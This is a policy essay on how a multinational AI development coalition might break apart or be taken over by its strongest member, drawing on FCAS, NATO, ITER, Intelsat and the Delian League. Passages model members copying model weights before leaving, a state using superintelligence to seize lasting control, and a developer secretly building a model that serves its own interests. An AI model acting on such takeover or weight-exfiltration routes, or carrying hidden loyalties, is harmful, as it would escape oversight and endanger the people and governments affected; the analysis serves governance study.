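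De Gaulle's pressure had not given him a share in directing the alliance, and France's withdrawal from the command made it easier for the other members to agree. In 1967 they adopted a strategy of flexible response, which France had opposed. France was still outside the command in 2003, so it had no veto when the Defence Planning Committee took up Turkey's defence. It rejoined in 2009.

### The fighter that France and Germany dropped

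In 2017 France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a €100 billion project for a fighter jet, drones and a secure network to connect them. Dassault represented France, while Airbus represented Germany and later Spain, which joined in 2019. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, says France was guaranteed the lead on the fighter. Spain's entry complicated the division of work, according to FlightGlobal.

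By mid-2025 Dassault was reportedly ready to leave unless it got far more of the work. FlightGlobal (2025) reported that Trappier denied wanting 80 per cent but objected to holding "a vote before every decision" and wanted a lead company that could choose its own subcontractors. He said that every ambitious industrial project had a clear leader.

The French and German leaders gave up on the joint fighter in June 2026, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). Chancellor Merz had said that Germany did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on an aircraft carrier. Trappier thought Dassault could build a fighter with French partners for well below €50 billion, though that figure is hard to compare with the €100 billion for FCAS, which also covered the drones and the network. Still, the two countries wanted different aircraft and France believed it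 could manage alone, so they had little left to gain from a deal. Dassault's pressure helped to end the project but did not win it control of the joint fighter.

France kept the most from the collapsed FCAS programme. Its defence minister said that almost all of the €2.5 billion invested would remain useful, according to Space War's *France to keep working on fighter jet through 2040*. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* that by October France was planning a national fighter that could fly conventional missions in 2040. The head of its air force still wanted to work with Germany on the network.

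*Kampfjet-Nachfolge* (Linnemann, 2026) reports that Germany still had no replacement project in mid-November. Germany could try to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme, GCAP, which aims to have aircraft in service by 2035. But Italy's defence minister reportedly wanted to make Germany only an observer, with no part in the design. The Italian government replied that observer status would be a first step towards full membership. Germany's other main option is a new European project with Spain and perhaps Sweden, which would not be ready until the early 2040s. Germany's defence minister plans to choose by the end of March 2027.

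Spain also lost the joint fighter, and its defence minister called the decision to end the project very worrying for Europe, according to Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) warns that Europe may repeat the mistake of the 1980s and 1990s, when it developed three competing fighters.

### Leaving with a copy

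France left FCAS with years of research but still needs well over a decade to turn it into a working fighter. A member of an AI project might leave with a working system. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes. The departing member would still need many chips to run the model for millions of users or to train a better one, and people who knew how the project worked, though those people could leave with the member.

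Members may be most tempted to leave just before a breakthrough. Suppose the first group to build a certain system gains 100 and everyone else gains nothing. A member with a fifth of the equity can stay, in which case the project is sure to succeed and the member shares the gain, or it can leave with a copy of the latest model and pay all the remaining costs itself.

| When the member decides | Remaining cost | Its chance of finishing first alone | Value of staying | Value of leaving |
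|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 30 | 10% | 14 | −20 |
| One month before | 3 | 50% | 19.4 | 47 |

The member therefore stays for almost two years while its partners pay most of the bills, then leaves in the last month. The partners can foresee this, so each has a reason to hide results from the others or to leave first. Two groups would then be racing with nearly the same technology, and neither would want to stop for safety tests.

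Leaving is more attractive to members with smaller stakes. With a month to go, the US would need about a 53 per cent chance of finishing first to make leaving worth the loss of its 52 per cent of the equity, but Canada, with less than 2 per cent, would need only about a 5 per cent chance. Canada might not have enough computers for even a 5 per cent chance, though it could offer its copy to a country that did.

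These results depend on the winner taking everything. If an AI lead produced its benefits over many years, and competitors caught up quickly, being first by a month would be worth much less and members would have more reason to stay. Dividing the keys to the weights would also reduce the temptation to leave, although staff would still know much of the method.

### Outside offers and the supply-chain threat

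A government may also leave because an outsider offers it benefits for doing so. Leicht expects the US to try to split his proposed coalition by making offers to one member at a time. It might, for example, promise the UK large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls. He doubts that the UK would refuse. Each departure would make the project less likely to succeed, so a smaller offer would be enough to win over the next member.

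This is why Leicht wants members to commit their resources irrevocably. They would own shares in the project, and a member that left too early would lose what it had put in. Suppose Canada has paid $50 billion and expects its shares to be worth $60 billion. If it could leave with its $50 billion, an American offer worth just over $10 billion would tempt it, but the offer would have to exceed $60 billion if Canada had to forfeit everything.

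Forfeiture stops deterring members from leaving when the project is in trouble. If Canada came to think its shares were worth only $5 billion, an offer of $6 billion would be enough to persuade it to leave, however much it had already paid. The coalition would then lose members when it most needed them.

Leicht's other defence, which he calls a coercion shield, is a shared threat by the members to restrict exports of chipmaking machines and raw materials if the US stopped selling chips to the project. They would also restrict memory chips if Japan or South Korea had joined. He aims the threat partly at Nvidia, which needs those supplies and could lobby the US government to allow the sales. The demand is modest, since the US would only have to keep allowing chip exports. He also counts on American officials thinking that the project will fail and isn't worth a fight.

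Forethought lists other threats that partners could use to bring the US into a joint project. They could sell chipmaking machines to China, forbid their citizens to work on US projects, or close their markets to American AI. In the bargaining example, these threats work by reducing the 90 that the US could get alone.

The coercion shield depends heavily on ASML's machines, so the US could try to break it with one generous offer to the Dutch government. ASML also uses light sources made in California, so the US could retaliate against the company directly. Even if the members carried out the threat, they might not get the chips. Leicht himself calls the shield a highly risky bet, because the coalition would be using its best leverage to protect the project instead of bargaining for access to American models.

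### The terms of exit

A treaty can make leaving harder in several ways, and each has a different weakness when the members share an AI system.

| Term | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Gives the others time to negotiate | The leaver may copy the model before it gives notice |
| Exit payment | Raises the price of an outside offer | It may be small compared with the value of a breakthrough |
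| Continuing limits | Forbid a leaver to use the weights or train a rival model | Somebody has to inspect a state that has left |
| Expulsion | Cuts off a member that breaks the rules | The expelled state has less reason to obey any rule |

Most international organisations require members to give six months to a year's notice before leaving, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who advise the other members to use that time to look for reforms. A coalition could also suspend the departing member's access to new models during the notice period. This would protect later work but not anything the member had already copied, so the main safeguards have to be in place from the start.

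ITER's 2006 treaty has unusually strict exit terms. No member could leave in the first ten years, and one that leaves later still owes its full share of the construction costs. A similar payment rule would help an AI project finish its data centres after a member left. But a government that expected to win an AI race would probably be willing to pay even $50 billion to leave.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how hard it is to enforce limits on a state that has left. North Korea gave the required three months' notice in 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that only one day of the notice period remained, and left. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could state that limits on using the project's technology continue after exit, but to enforce them inspectors would have to find a copied model that could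 be running in any large data centre.

Expulsion may be necessary if a member steals the model's weights, but it can turn a dispute into a permanent split. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from the West African bloc ECOWAS after regional organisations suspended them over military coups, and formed their own alliance. An AI coalition could first suspend a member's access to the model but let the member keep sending representatives to meetings, so that it still had a reason to negotiate.

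The main objection to strict exit terms is that states may refuse to join. Daßler and colleagues studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where they needed unanimity. They interpret these clauses as insurance for states that cannot veto harmful decisions. When the EU expanded eastwards, for example, the new members demanded a right to leave. The finding is a correlation, but other states would plausibly want the same insurance in an AI coalition where the US has most of the votes.

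Their model can also show how exit terms affect the members that stay. Suppose membership is worth 10 to New Zealand, and the majority can adopt policies that shift some of that value to itself. New Zealand will stay unless leaving would be better.

- If it can leave freely and ends up with nothing, the majority can take up to 10.
- If it has to pay 5 to leave, the majority can take up to 15, and New Zealand may end up worse off than if it had never joined.
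- If it can leave and remain a customer, with access worth 6, the majority can take only 4.

A cautious New Zealand would therefore refuse a treaty with a large exit payment, unless it also had a veto over decisions that could harm it. Guaranteed access for former members would make joining safer, but it would make leaving more attractive. The project could run short of money if too many members left.

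The founders could reduce this conflict by separating the right to leave from the right to take the technology. A member could stop paying, withdraw its staff and remain a customer, but it would have to give up its key and any copy of the weights. The treaty could also set stricter terms for members that can do more damage by leaving. ITER's treaty doesn't allow the EU, which hosts the reactor, to withdraw. An AI treaty could bar a host state from leaving until the project had moved its models to another country and inspectors had checked that no copies remained.

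## Whether the strongest member takes over

A government can stay in a coalition, keep its vote and pay its share, and still lose its influence over what the coalition does. Its officials might first get test results a week later than American officials do, then receive every proposal in finished form, and eventually vote on releases that have in effect already happened. Drift is this kind of shift in control, which happens without anyone breaking the treaty or changing the written rules. Researchers have studied unequal alliances for sixty years and still disagree about whether drift is the normal outcome.

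### What the theories predict

In 1991 the political scientist James Morrow described an alliance between a strong state and a weak one as a trade in which the strong state provides security and the weak one gives up some autonomy, such as by hosting bases or letting its partner influence its policies. According to Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, Morrow tested this on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He expected an ally with growing military power to demand more autonomy from its partner, and an ally in decline to face such demands. If the US pulled further ahead in AI, Canada would be in the position of the declining ally and would have to concede more for the same access.

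An ally that contributes more does not necessarily regain autonomy. Japan has raised its military spending for most of the past six decades and now cooperates with the US far beyond its own territory. But Miyaoka found that the area of US bases in Japan hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and Japan has helped pay for the US forces there since 1978. However, the bases also protect Japan, so its government may want some of these apparent concessions.

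Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked who pays for an alliance. Defence that deters a common enemy protects every ally at once, so each ally buys more only if its own benefit from the extra protection justifies the cost. They illustrate this with two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose a unit of defence costs 8. Big Atlantis values the qth unit at 20 − q, and Little Atlantis, which is half the size, values it at half as much. Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 12 units and Little Atlantis would buy 4. Once they are allies, Big Atlantis's 12 units protect both. Another unit would be worth only 4 to Little Atlantis, so it buys nothing and Big Atlantis pays for everything. The alliance also has too little defence, since one more unit would cost 8 and be worth about 12 to the two countries together.

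In practice the difference is smaller, because free protection leaves a small country with more money, some of which it spends on defence. In 1964 the US spent 9.0 per cent of its national income on defence, Germany 5.5, Belgium 3.7 and Luxembourg 1.7. Across NATO's fourteen members with armed forces, the rank correlation between a country's size and the share it spent was 0.49. Portugal, a small country that was fighting to keep Angola, spent 7.7 per cent. Without Portugal the correlation would be 0.73.

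Later studies give less support to the idea that the smallest allies contribute least. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, point out that the US has military interests worldwide and Denmark does not, so the US would spend more anyway. They instead measured how each ally's spending grew in response to American and Soviet increases between 1956 and 1988. Most of the smaller allies did free-ride, but the smallest of them did so no more than the others. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances and found little evidence that members with a small share of the group's economy free-ride.

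A NATO member's closeness to the enemy now seems to affect the share of GDP it spends on defence more than its size does. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) forecasts that Lithuania will spend 5.33 per cent of its GDP on defence this year and Estonia 5.11 per cent, while the US spends between 3 and 3.5 per cent. The US still accounted for 60 per cent of NATO members' total defence spending in 2025 and 52 per cent of their combined GDP, according to Airforce Technology (2026).

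Paying most of the cost does not guarantee control. Olson and Zeckhauser thought small allies usually have the advantage in bargaining. The largest ally values the common defence most, so it would hurt itself by withholding its contribution, and it has little to gain from forcing a small ally to pay more. But they noticed that allies sometimes pay more in return for influence over policy. An ally that gets the policy it wants then values the alliance more and pays still more, while the others lose interest and pay less. In an AI project, the US could gradually gain control this way without intending to.

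A leader may even prefer its partners to contribute little. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* argues that allies bargain over their contributions, and that the allies able to contribute most are also best able to manage alone. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* describes unequal contributions as a conscious choice, because a leader may limit its larger allies' forces to keep its influence over them. Lanoszka's *Do Allies Really Free Ride* attributes Europe's apparent free-riding to a Cold War bargain in which European allies did not acquire nuclear weapons. If Germany paid little into an AI project and trained no frontier models of its own, the US might consider the lost money a small price for avoiding a competitor.

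*Conclusions* (Stone, 2011) describes international organisations as making decisions both through votes and formal rules and through power and informal influence. In Stone's account, the formal rules hold in normal times, but the leading state overrides them informally when it cares enough about the outcome. The other members tolerate this as long as it is rare and they value the leader's participation. During Mexico's financial crisis in early 1995, for example, the IMF raised its planned loan from $7.8 billion to $17.8 billion within days, under US pressure. Several European directors abstained, partly because they had so little notice.

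John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a state that wins a major war may choose to limit its own power by joining institutions that restrain it. Weaker states then accept its leadership because they have less reason to fear it. The leader doesn't have to force them to obey, and the institutions may still favour it after its power has declined.

In *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971), Robert Keohane explained how small states get their way with the US by dealing separately with its military, other agencies and domestic interest groups, as well as its diplomats. In the early 1960s, Portugal got the US to soften its criticism of Portuguese rule in Angola by leaving the future of American bases in the Azores uncertain.

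Applied to the nine-state coalition, the theories make different predictions:

| Theory | What should happen if the US lead keeps growing |
|---|---|
| Morrow | Partners give up more control in return for the same access |
| Olson and Zeckhauser | The US pays more than its share, but partners can still bargain |
| Stone | Votes settle routine questions, and the US overrides them in a crisis |
| Ikenberry | The US accepts limits only if it needs consent or expects its lead to shrink |
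| Keohane | Partners that have something the US needs win on particular issues |

The more hopeful predictions, from Olson and Zeckhauser, Ikenberry, and Keohane, all depend on the leader still valuing what its partners can give or withhold. If AI systems could replace everything the partners contribute, Morrow's and Stone's theories would be the better guides.

### Athens, NATO and Intelsat

The clearest case of a takeover is the Delian League, which Athens and other Greek cities founded in 478 BC to continue the war against Persia. According to the Athenian historian Thucydides, the allies were independent at first and decided together in meetings on the island of Delos. Each ally supplied warships or paid money. Over time most chose to pay, because their citizens disliked serving far from home.

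Athens used its allies' payments to build up its navy. When Naxos tried to leave in about 470 BC, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. Thasos rebelled a few years later and lost its walls and its fleet. The treasury moved to Athens in 454 BC, and by 431 BC Chios and the cities of Lesbos were the only members still supplying ships. Thucydides blames the allies, because they had paid for the Athenian fleet and lacked the ships and experience to resist it.

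Athens took control of its allies even though they had votes in the alliance. In a speech that Thucydides reports, envoys from Mytilene, a city on Lesbos, say that the allies had too many separate votes to unite against Athens. They add that Athens used the strong allies to subdue the weak ones first.

A government that closed its own AI laboratory and paid for training runs in Texas would be making much the same exchange as Athens's allies did. Forethought's nine-state plan would involve roughly this exchange, because members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. One large difference is that Athens used force against allies that tried to leave, which the US has not done to members of NATO. But force was not the only reason Athens kept control, because the allies had lost the ability to resist before many of them wanted to.

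NATO's military command is a milder case. In December 1950 the allies asked for an American general, Dwight Eisenhower, as their first supreme commander, and every one since has been American. They wanted an American because the US would find it harder to stay out of a war if an American commanded the allied forces. American command has had limits. No European ally sent combat troops to Vietnam, and France was able to leave the command in 1966. The US pays only about 14.9 per cent of NATO's common funds, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), so its influence comes mainly from its own forces. A partner in an AI project should likewise look more at who owns the computers than at the common budget.

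Intelsat is the main case against takeover, since the US share of its votes fell from 61 per cent to no more than 40. Writers can choose Athens or Intelsat depending on whether they expect takeover, so neither case is strong evidence of how often it happens. Historians also tend to call an alliance an empire once its leader has taken over completely, so lists of alliances leave out the worst cases. A fair test would start with every joint project in which one member held most of the votes or resources, and only then look at how each one ended. Morrow and Alley used large samples, which are less selective, but they measured how alliances formed, how long they lasted and what members spent, not who controlled them.

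The Greek allies gave up their ships, whereas Intelsat's other members sent more traffic through the satellites over time and gained votes as a result. This suggests that partners keep their influence if their own capabilities grow with the project, though the two cases differ in too many ways to prove it.

### How control could shift in an AI project

The US could gradually gain control of the coalition through hiring. The most experienced people work for US companies, and under Forethought's plan the coalition would hire one or more of those companies to build the AI. A director who chose the best applicants might fill nearly every senior post with people from the same few firms in San Francisco. Security rules could have the same effect if they let the US decide who could work on the newest model. New Zealand, for example, might then have to vote on releasing a model that none of its own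 people had used.

Partners without staff in the project have to rely on what others tell them. Suppose American officials see a test result on Monday and the other governments get a summary on Friday, two days before a vote on a release. The partners can vote against it, but they have no time to run their own tests. Whoever writes the summary also decides which results to include. The problem is worse if the US also controls the agenda, because it could wait to propose a release until hospitals and ministries were already expecting it.

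Larger training runs could shift control to the member best able to pay for them. Suppose the first run costs $100 billion and the next $1 trillion. The eight smaller founders pay their 15 per cent of the first run but can raise only $50 billion for the second, so the US covers the missing $100 billion. If equity were proportional to total payments over both runs, the smaller founders' share would fall from 15 to 6 per cent, and the US share would rise from 52 to 61 per cent.

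Forethought's draft treaty sets fixed percentages, so this would not happen automatically, but the US could demand more equity in return for covering the shortfall. A rule requiring six of the nine founders to agree would not weaken in this way, because Canada counts as one founder however little it pays.

### When AI replaces the partners' contributions

Partners have leverage over the US as long as it needs their researchers, money and equipment. Leicht expects most workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents. He says agents already write and run the code, while people mostly come up with ideas and go to meetings. In a simple model, however, foreign researchers do not lose their leverage steadily as AI takes over more of the work.

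Suppose a research programme would take people ten years, and AI does its part of the work a hundred times as fast as people would. The partners supply 30 per cent of the human researchers. If the partners withdraw their researchers, the human part takes about 1.43 times as long (1/0.7).

| Share of the work done by AI | Time with the partners | Extra time if they leave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
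| None | 10 years | 4.3 years | 43% |
| 50% | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 42% |
| 90% | 13 months | 5 months | 39% |
| 99% | 73 days | 16 days | 22% |
| All | 37 days | None | None |

In percentage terms, the partners matter almost as much at 90 per cent automation as at the start, because the work that people still do slows everything else. Their leverage then disappears over the last few per cent of automation. In calendar time, however, their leverage falls much earlier, as the delay they could cause shrinks from more than four years to five months.

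Which measure matters depends on the rival. If a Chinese project is speeding up at the same rate, a 39 per cent delay could lose the coalition its lead, and the US would still have good reason to keep its partners happy. The US could probably accept a five-month delay if the rival is far behind and not speeding up. In the model, the US also cannot replace the researchers who leave. If it could hire others within weeks, the partners would have little leverage at any stage.

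The partners may not notice how close they are to losing their leverage. If a Dutch minister asked the project's managers whether they still needed Dutch researchers when 90 per cent of the research was automated, they would truthfully say yes. If AI research was moving quickly, the answer could be no a few months later.

Partners would also find it hard to rebuild what they had given up. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models. A country without its own frontier model would therefore have to do the research with weaker agents or ask for permission to use better ones. It would also learn less by hiring from the leading labs as those labs divide up their work more strictly.

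Physical supplies should last longer as leverage, because even a very capable AI system would need time to build a factory. But under Forethought's plan, the partners would give up much of this leverage at the start. The plan's incentives for the US to join include first access to the newest chips, commitments to supply a certain number of them, and help in persuading ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand production. These commitments would help the project succeed, but they would also leave the US with more chips to use if the partners later stopped deliveries. The Dutch government could reduce this risk by tying each delivery to a right it wanted, such as access for its evaluators, instead of promising the whole supply in return for a vote.

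### A project that becomes a government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if this imbalance applied to the whole world. It assumes that developers can make AI systems follow the goals they are given. Somebody would then have to choose those goals, most obviously the project's governing board. If AI research sped up enough to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the board would control systems that nobody else could match. It might be able to disarm other countries without a fight, or stop them from building similar systems. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had planned one.

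The argument depends on how fast AI progresses, how long fast progress lasts and how much of it happens inside one project. Forethought says none of these is known, and lists other outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and not much changes. It also expects a government to step in before a private company gains this much power, but a project run by governments has no such authority above it.

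Forethought tentatively concludes, among other things, that several democracies should control the project together, though it does not present this as its overall view. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a version of the same note on a discussion forum, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a simple calculation. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader of a democracy would try to turn the project into an autocracy, and four such leaders had to cooperate to do so, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent.

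This is a good argument for requiring several governments to agree, but the figure is too optimistic because it assumes that the leaders are independent. Suppose the US president has the same 20 per cent chance of trying, and then a 50 per cent chance of pressuring each of the other three into going along. The chance would be 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5 per cent, about sixteen times as high. The calculation also applies only to decisions that need four governments. Under Forethought's own plan the US decides most questions alone, so for those the chance is still 20 per cent.

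A forum commenter objected that nobody has tested democratic institutions where elected leaders could gain so much power so quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer governments to companies largely because democracy is the best way of handling political power that people have tried. The objection is a reason to doubt that elections and parliaments would be enough, though it doesn't strengthen the case for companies.

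Forethought also wants each member's share of the votes to be weighted and fixed. With one vote per country, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the US's voting power per person. But if votes followed population, a country could gain power after AGI by increasing its population very quickly, perhaps by creating digital people who counted as citizens. Fixed weights prevent this, although Forethought accepts that they could become very unfair as populations changed.

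Fixed votes would also protect partners that couldn't afford the larger training runs. But the US would get no additional votes for additional money, so it might prefer to fund the next run outside the project. Fixed votes would therefore do little for the other partners unless the ban on outside training held.

Finally, Forethought argues that the treaty should be temporary, because people will design a better system once they have thought about it longer and have AI to help them. The point about knowledge is persuasive, but it doesn't account for the risk that the partners will be weaker when they renegotiate. Forethought's draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI to settle permanent arrangements, and by then the partners might have no leverage.

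A temporary treaty is therefore safe for the partners only if the US would want to avoid the default outcome. For example, the treaty could give each founder one vote on every decision if the members had not agreed on permanent rules by the deadline. To avoid that, the US would have to offer the partners terms they preferred. It could still break the treaty, but it would have to do so openly, whereas if the treaty simply expired, it could keep the computers and say that it had no further obligations.

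### Lending legitimacy to one state

A coalition could also make it easier for one state to dominate. Athens, for example, collected its allies' money in the name of the Delian League. Forethought says the US has a reason to join its proposed coalition because the plan lets the US "entrench its dominance in AI" through a monopoly that it largely controls. Many governments would refuse if the US alone ordered every other country to stop training large models, but the same order would be harder to resist if it came from nine democracies with a treaty.

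By joining the coalition, the partners would lose some of their ability to oppose the US from outside. According to *AGI and World Government*, other countries might restrain a single leading state by threatening to cut off parts it needs to make chips. This threat would work less well against a coalition, because the countries that make those parts could all be members.

A coalition could raise the risk of a US takeover even if it made an attempt less likely. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that without a coalition there is a 20 per cent chance that the US government tries to seize lasting control over other countries with AI, and a 30 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds. The overall risk is then 6 per cent. If a coalition halves the chance of an attempt but raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, the overall risk rises to 8 per cent. At that success rate, the coalition would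 reduce the risk only if it brought the chance of an attempt below 7.5 per cent.

Nobody knows the real figures, and a coalition might make a takeover by its strongest member less likely to succeed. Partners with staff inside the project could warn the public early, which customers of an American company could not do. The worry that a coalition would help a takeover is strongest when the other members have votes but no staff, computers or independent tests. Such members would add to the project's authority without being able to check how it was used.

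### What would still restrain the US

Many protections stop working when the US no longer needs its partners. The table describes how well some of them would work if the US had the best AI and could continue alone.

| Protection | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Threats to withhold money, researchers or chips | Hardly, except for future generations of chips |
| Votes and treaty promises | Only if the US chose to obey, or its courts and Congress made it |
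| Divided keys to the weights | For stored models, but the US could train a new one |
| Up-to-date models in data centres that partners run | Yes, while those models stay close to the best American ones |
| AI systems that refuse to serve a single country | Yes, if partners can check them and nobody can retrain them |

Partners' own data centres are the equivalent of the Greek allies' ships. To be useful, they need current models, staff who can run them without American help, and enough computing power to keep improving them. But each additional site that holds the weights is another place where somebody could steal them. A government that feared theft more than American dominance might reasonably choose fewer copies.

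The last protection in the table is unusual because it becomes more important as AI takes over the work. A president who wanted to misuse the project today would need hundreds of engineers to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to journalists. If AI systems did the engineers' jobs, only the systems could refuse. Under Forethought's draft treaty, limits on the AI's values should, for example, prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person.

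It would be hard for partners to check that the systems really have these values. The forum reader who doubted that democratic institutions were ready also pointed out that a developer could secretly build a model to serve its own interests. Testing the finished model might not reveal this, so partners would need to watch the training and know that nobody had changed the model afterwards. They should ask for this access while the US still needs them, because later they would have nothing to offer in return.

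### Signs that an observer could measure

Drift toward control by the strongest member is easier to stop early, and several of its signs can be counted. Most of these counts have to be compared with a record from the project's first months.

| Sign | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Staffing | The share of senior technical posts, and of people with full access to the newest model, from partner countries |
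| Information | The number of days between the US and the other members seeing a test result |
| Agenda | The share of approved proposals that a partner wrote or substantially changed |
| Financing | The partners' share of each new training run |
| Informal overrides | The number of important decisions taken before the council voted, or without a vote |
| Independent ability | How many months the best model that partners can run alone is behind the project's best |

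No single measure can show whether the strongest member is taking over. If the US never loses a vote, the members may agree, or the partners may have stopped opposing proposals that they expect to pass. If partners write fewer proposals, their officials may be satisfied. There is more cause for concern if several measures worsen together, especially if the partners' own models also fall further behind. In the Delian League, anyone counting the allies that still supplied ships would have had decades of warning.

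The project could also rehearse a withdrawal. Once a year, each partner's staff would stop work for a week, and the managers would record how much the project slowed down. This would test directly whether the US still needs the partners, but the warning would come late, because the results would change little until the partners' leverage was nearly gone. In the example above, even when AI does nine tenths of the work, the project still takes 39 per cent longer without the partners' researchers.

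The share of research that AI does is therefore a better trigger, even though the project can measure it only roughly. The treaty could require permanent voting rules to be in force before that share reaches, say, 80 per cent. If they weren't, new training runs would stop until they were. The US would then be negotiating while it still needed its partners' researchers, and a delay would hold up the US too.
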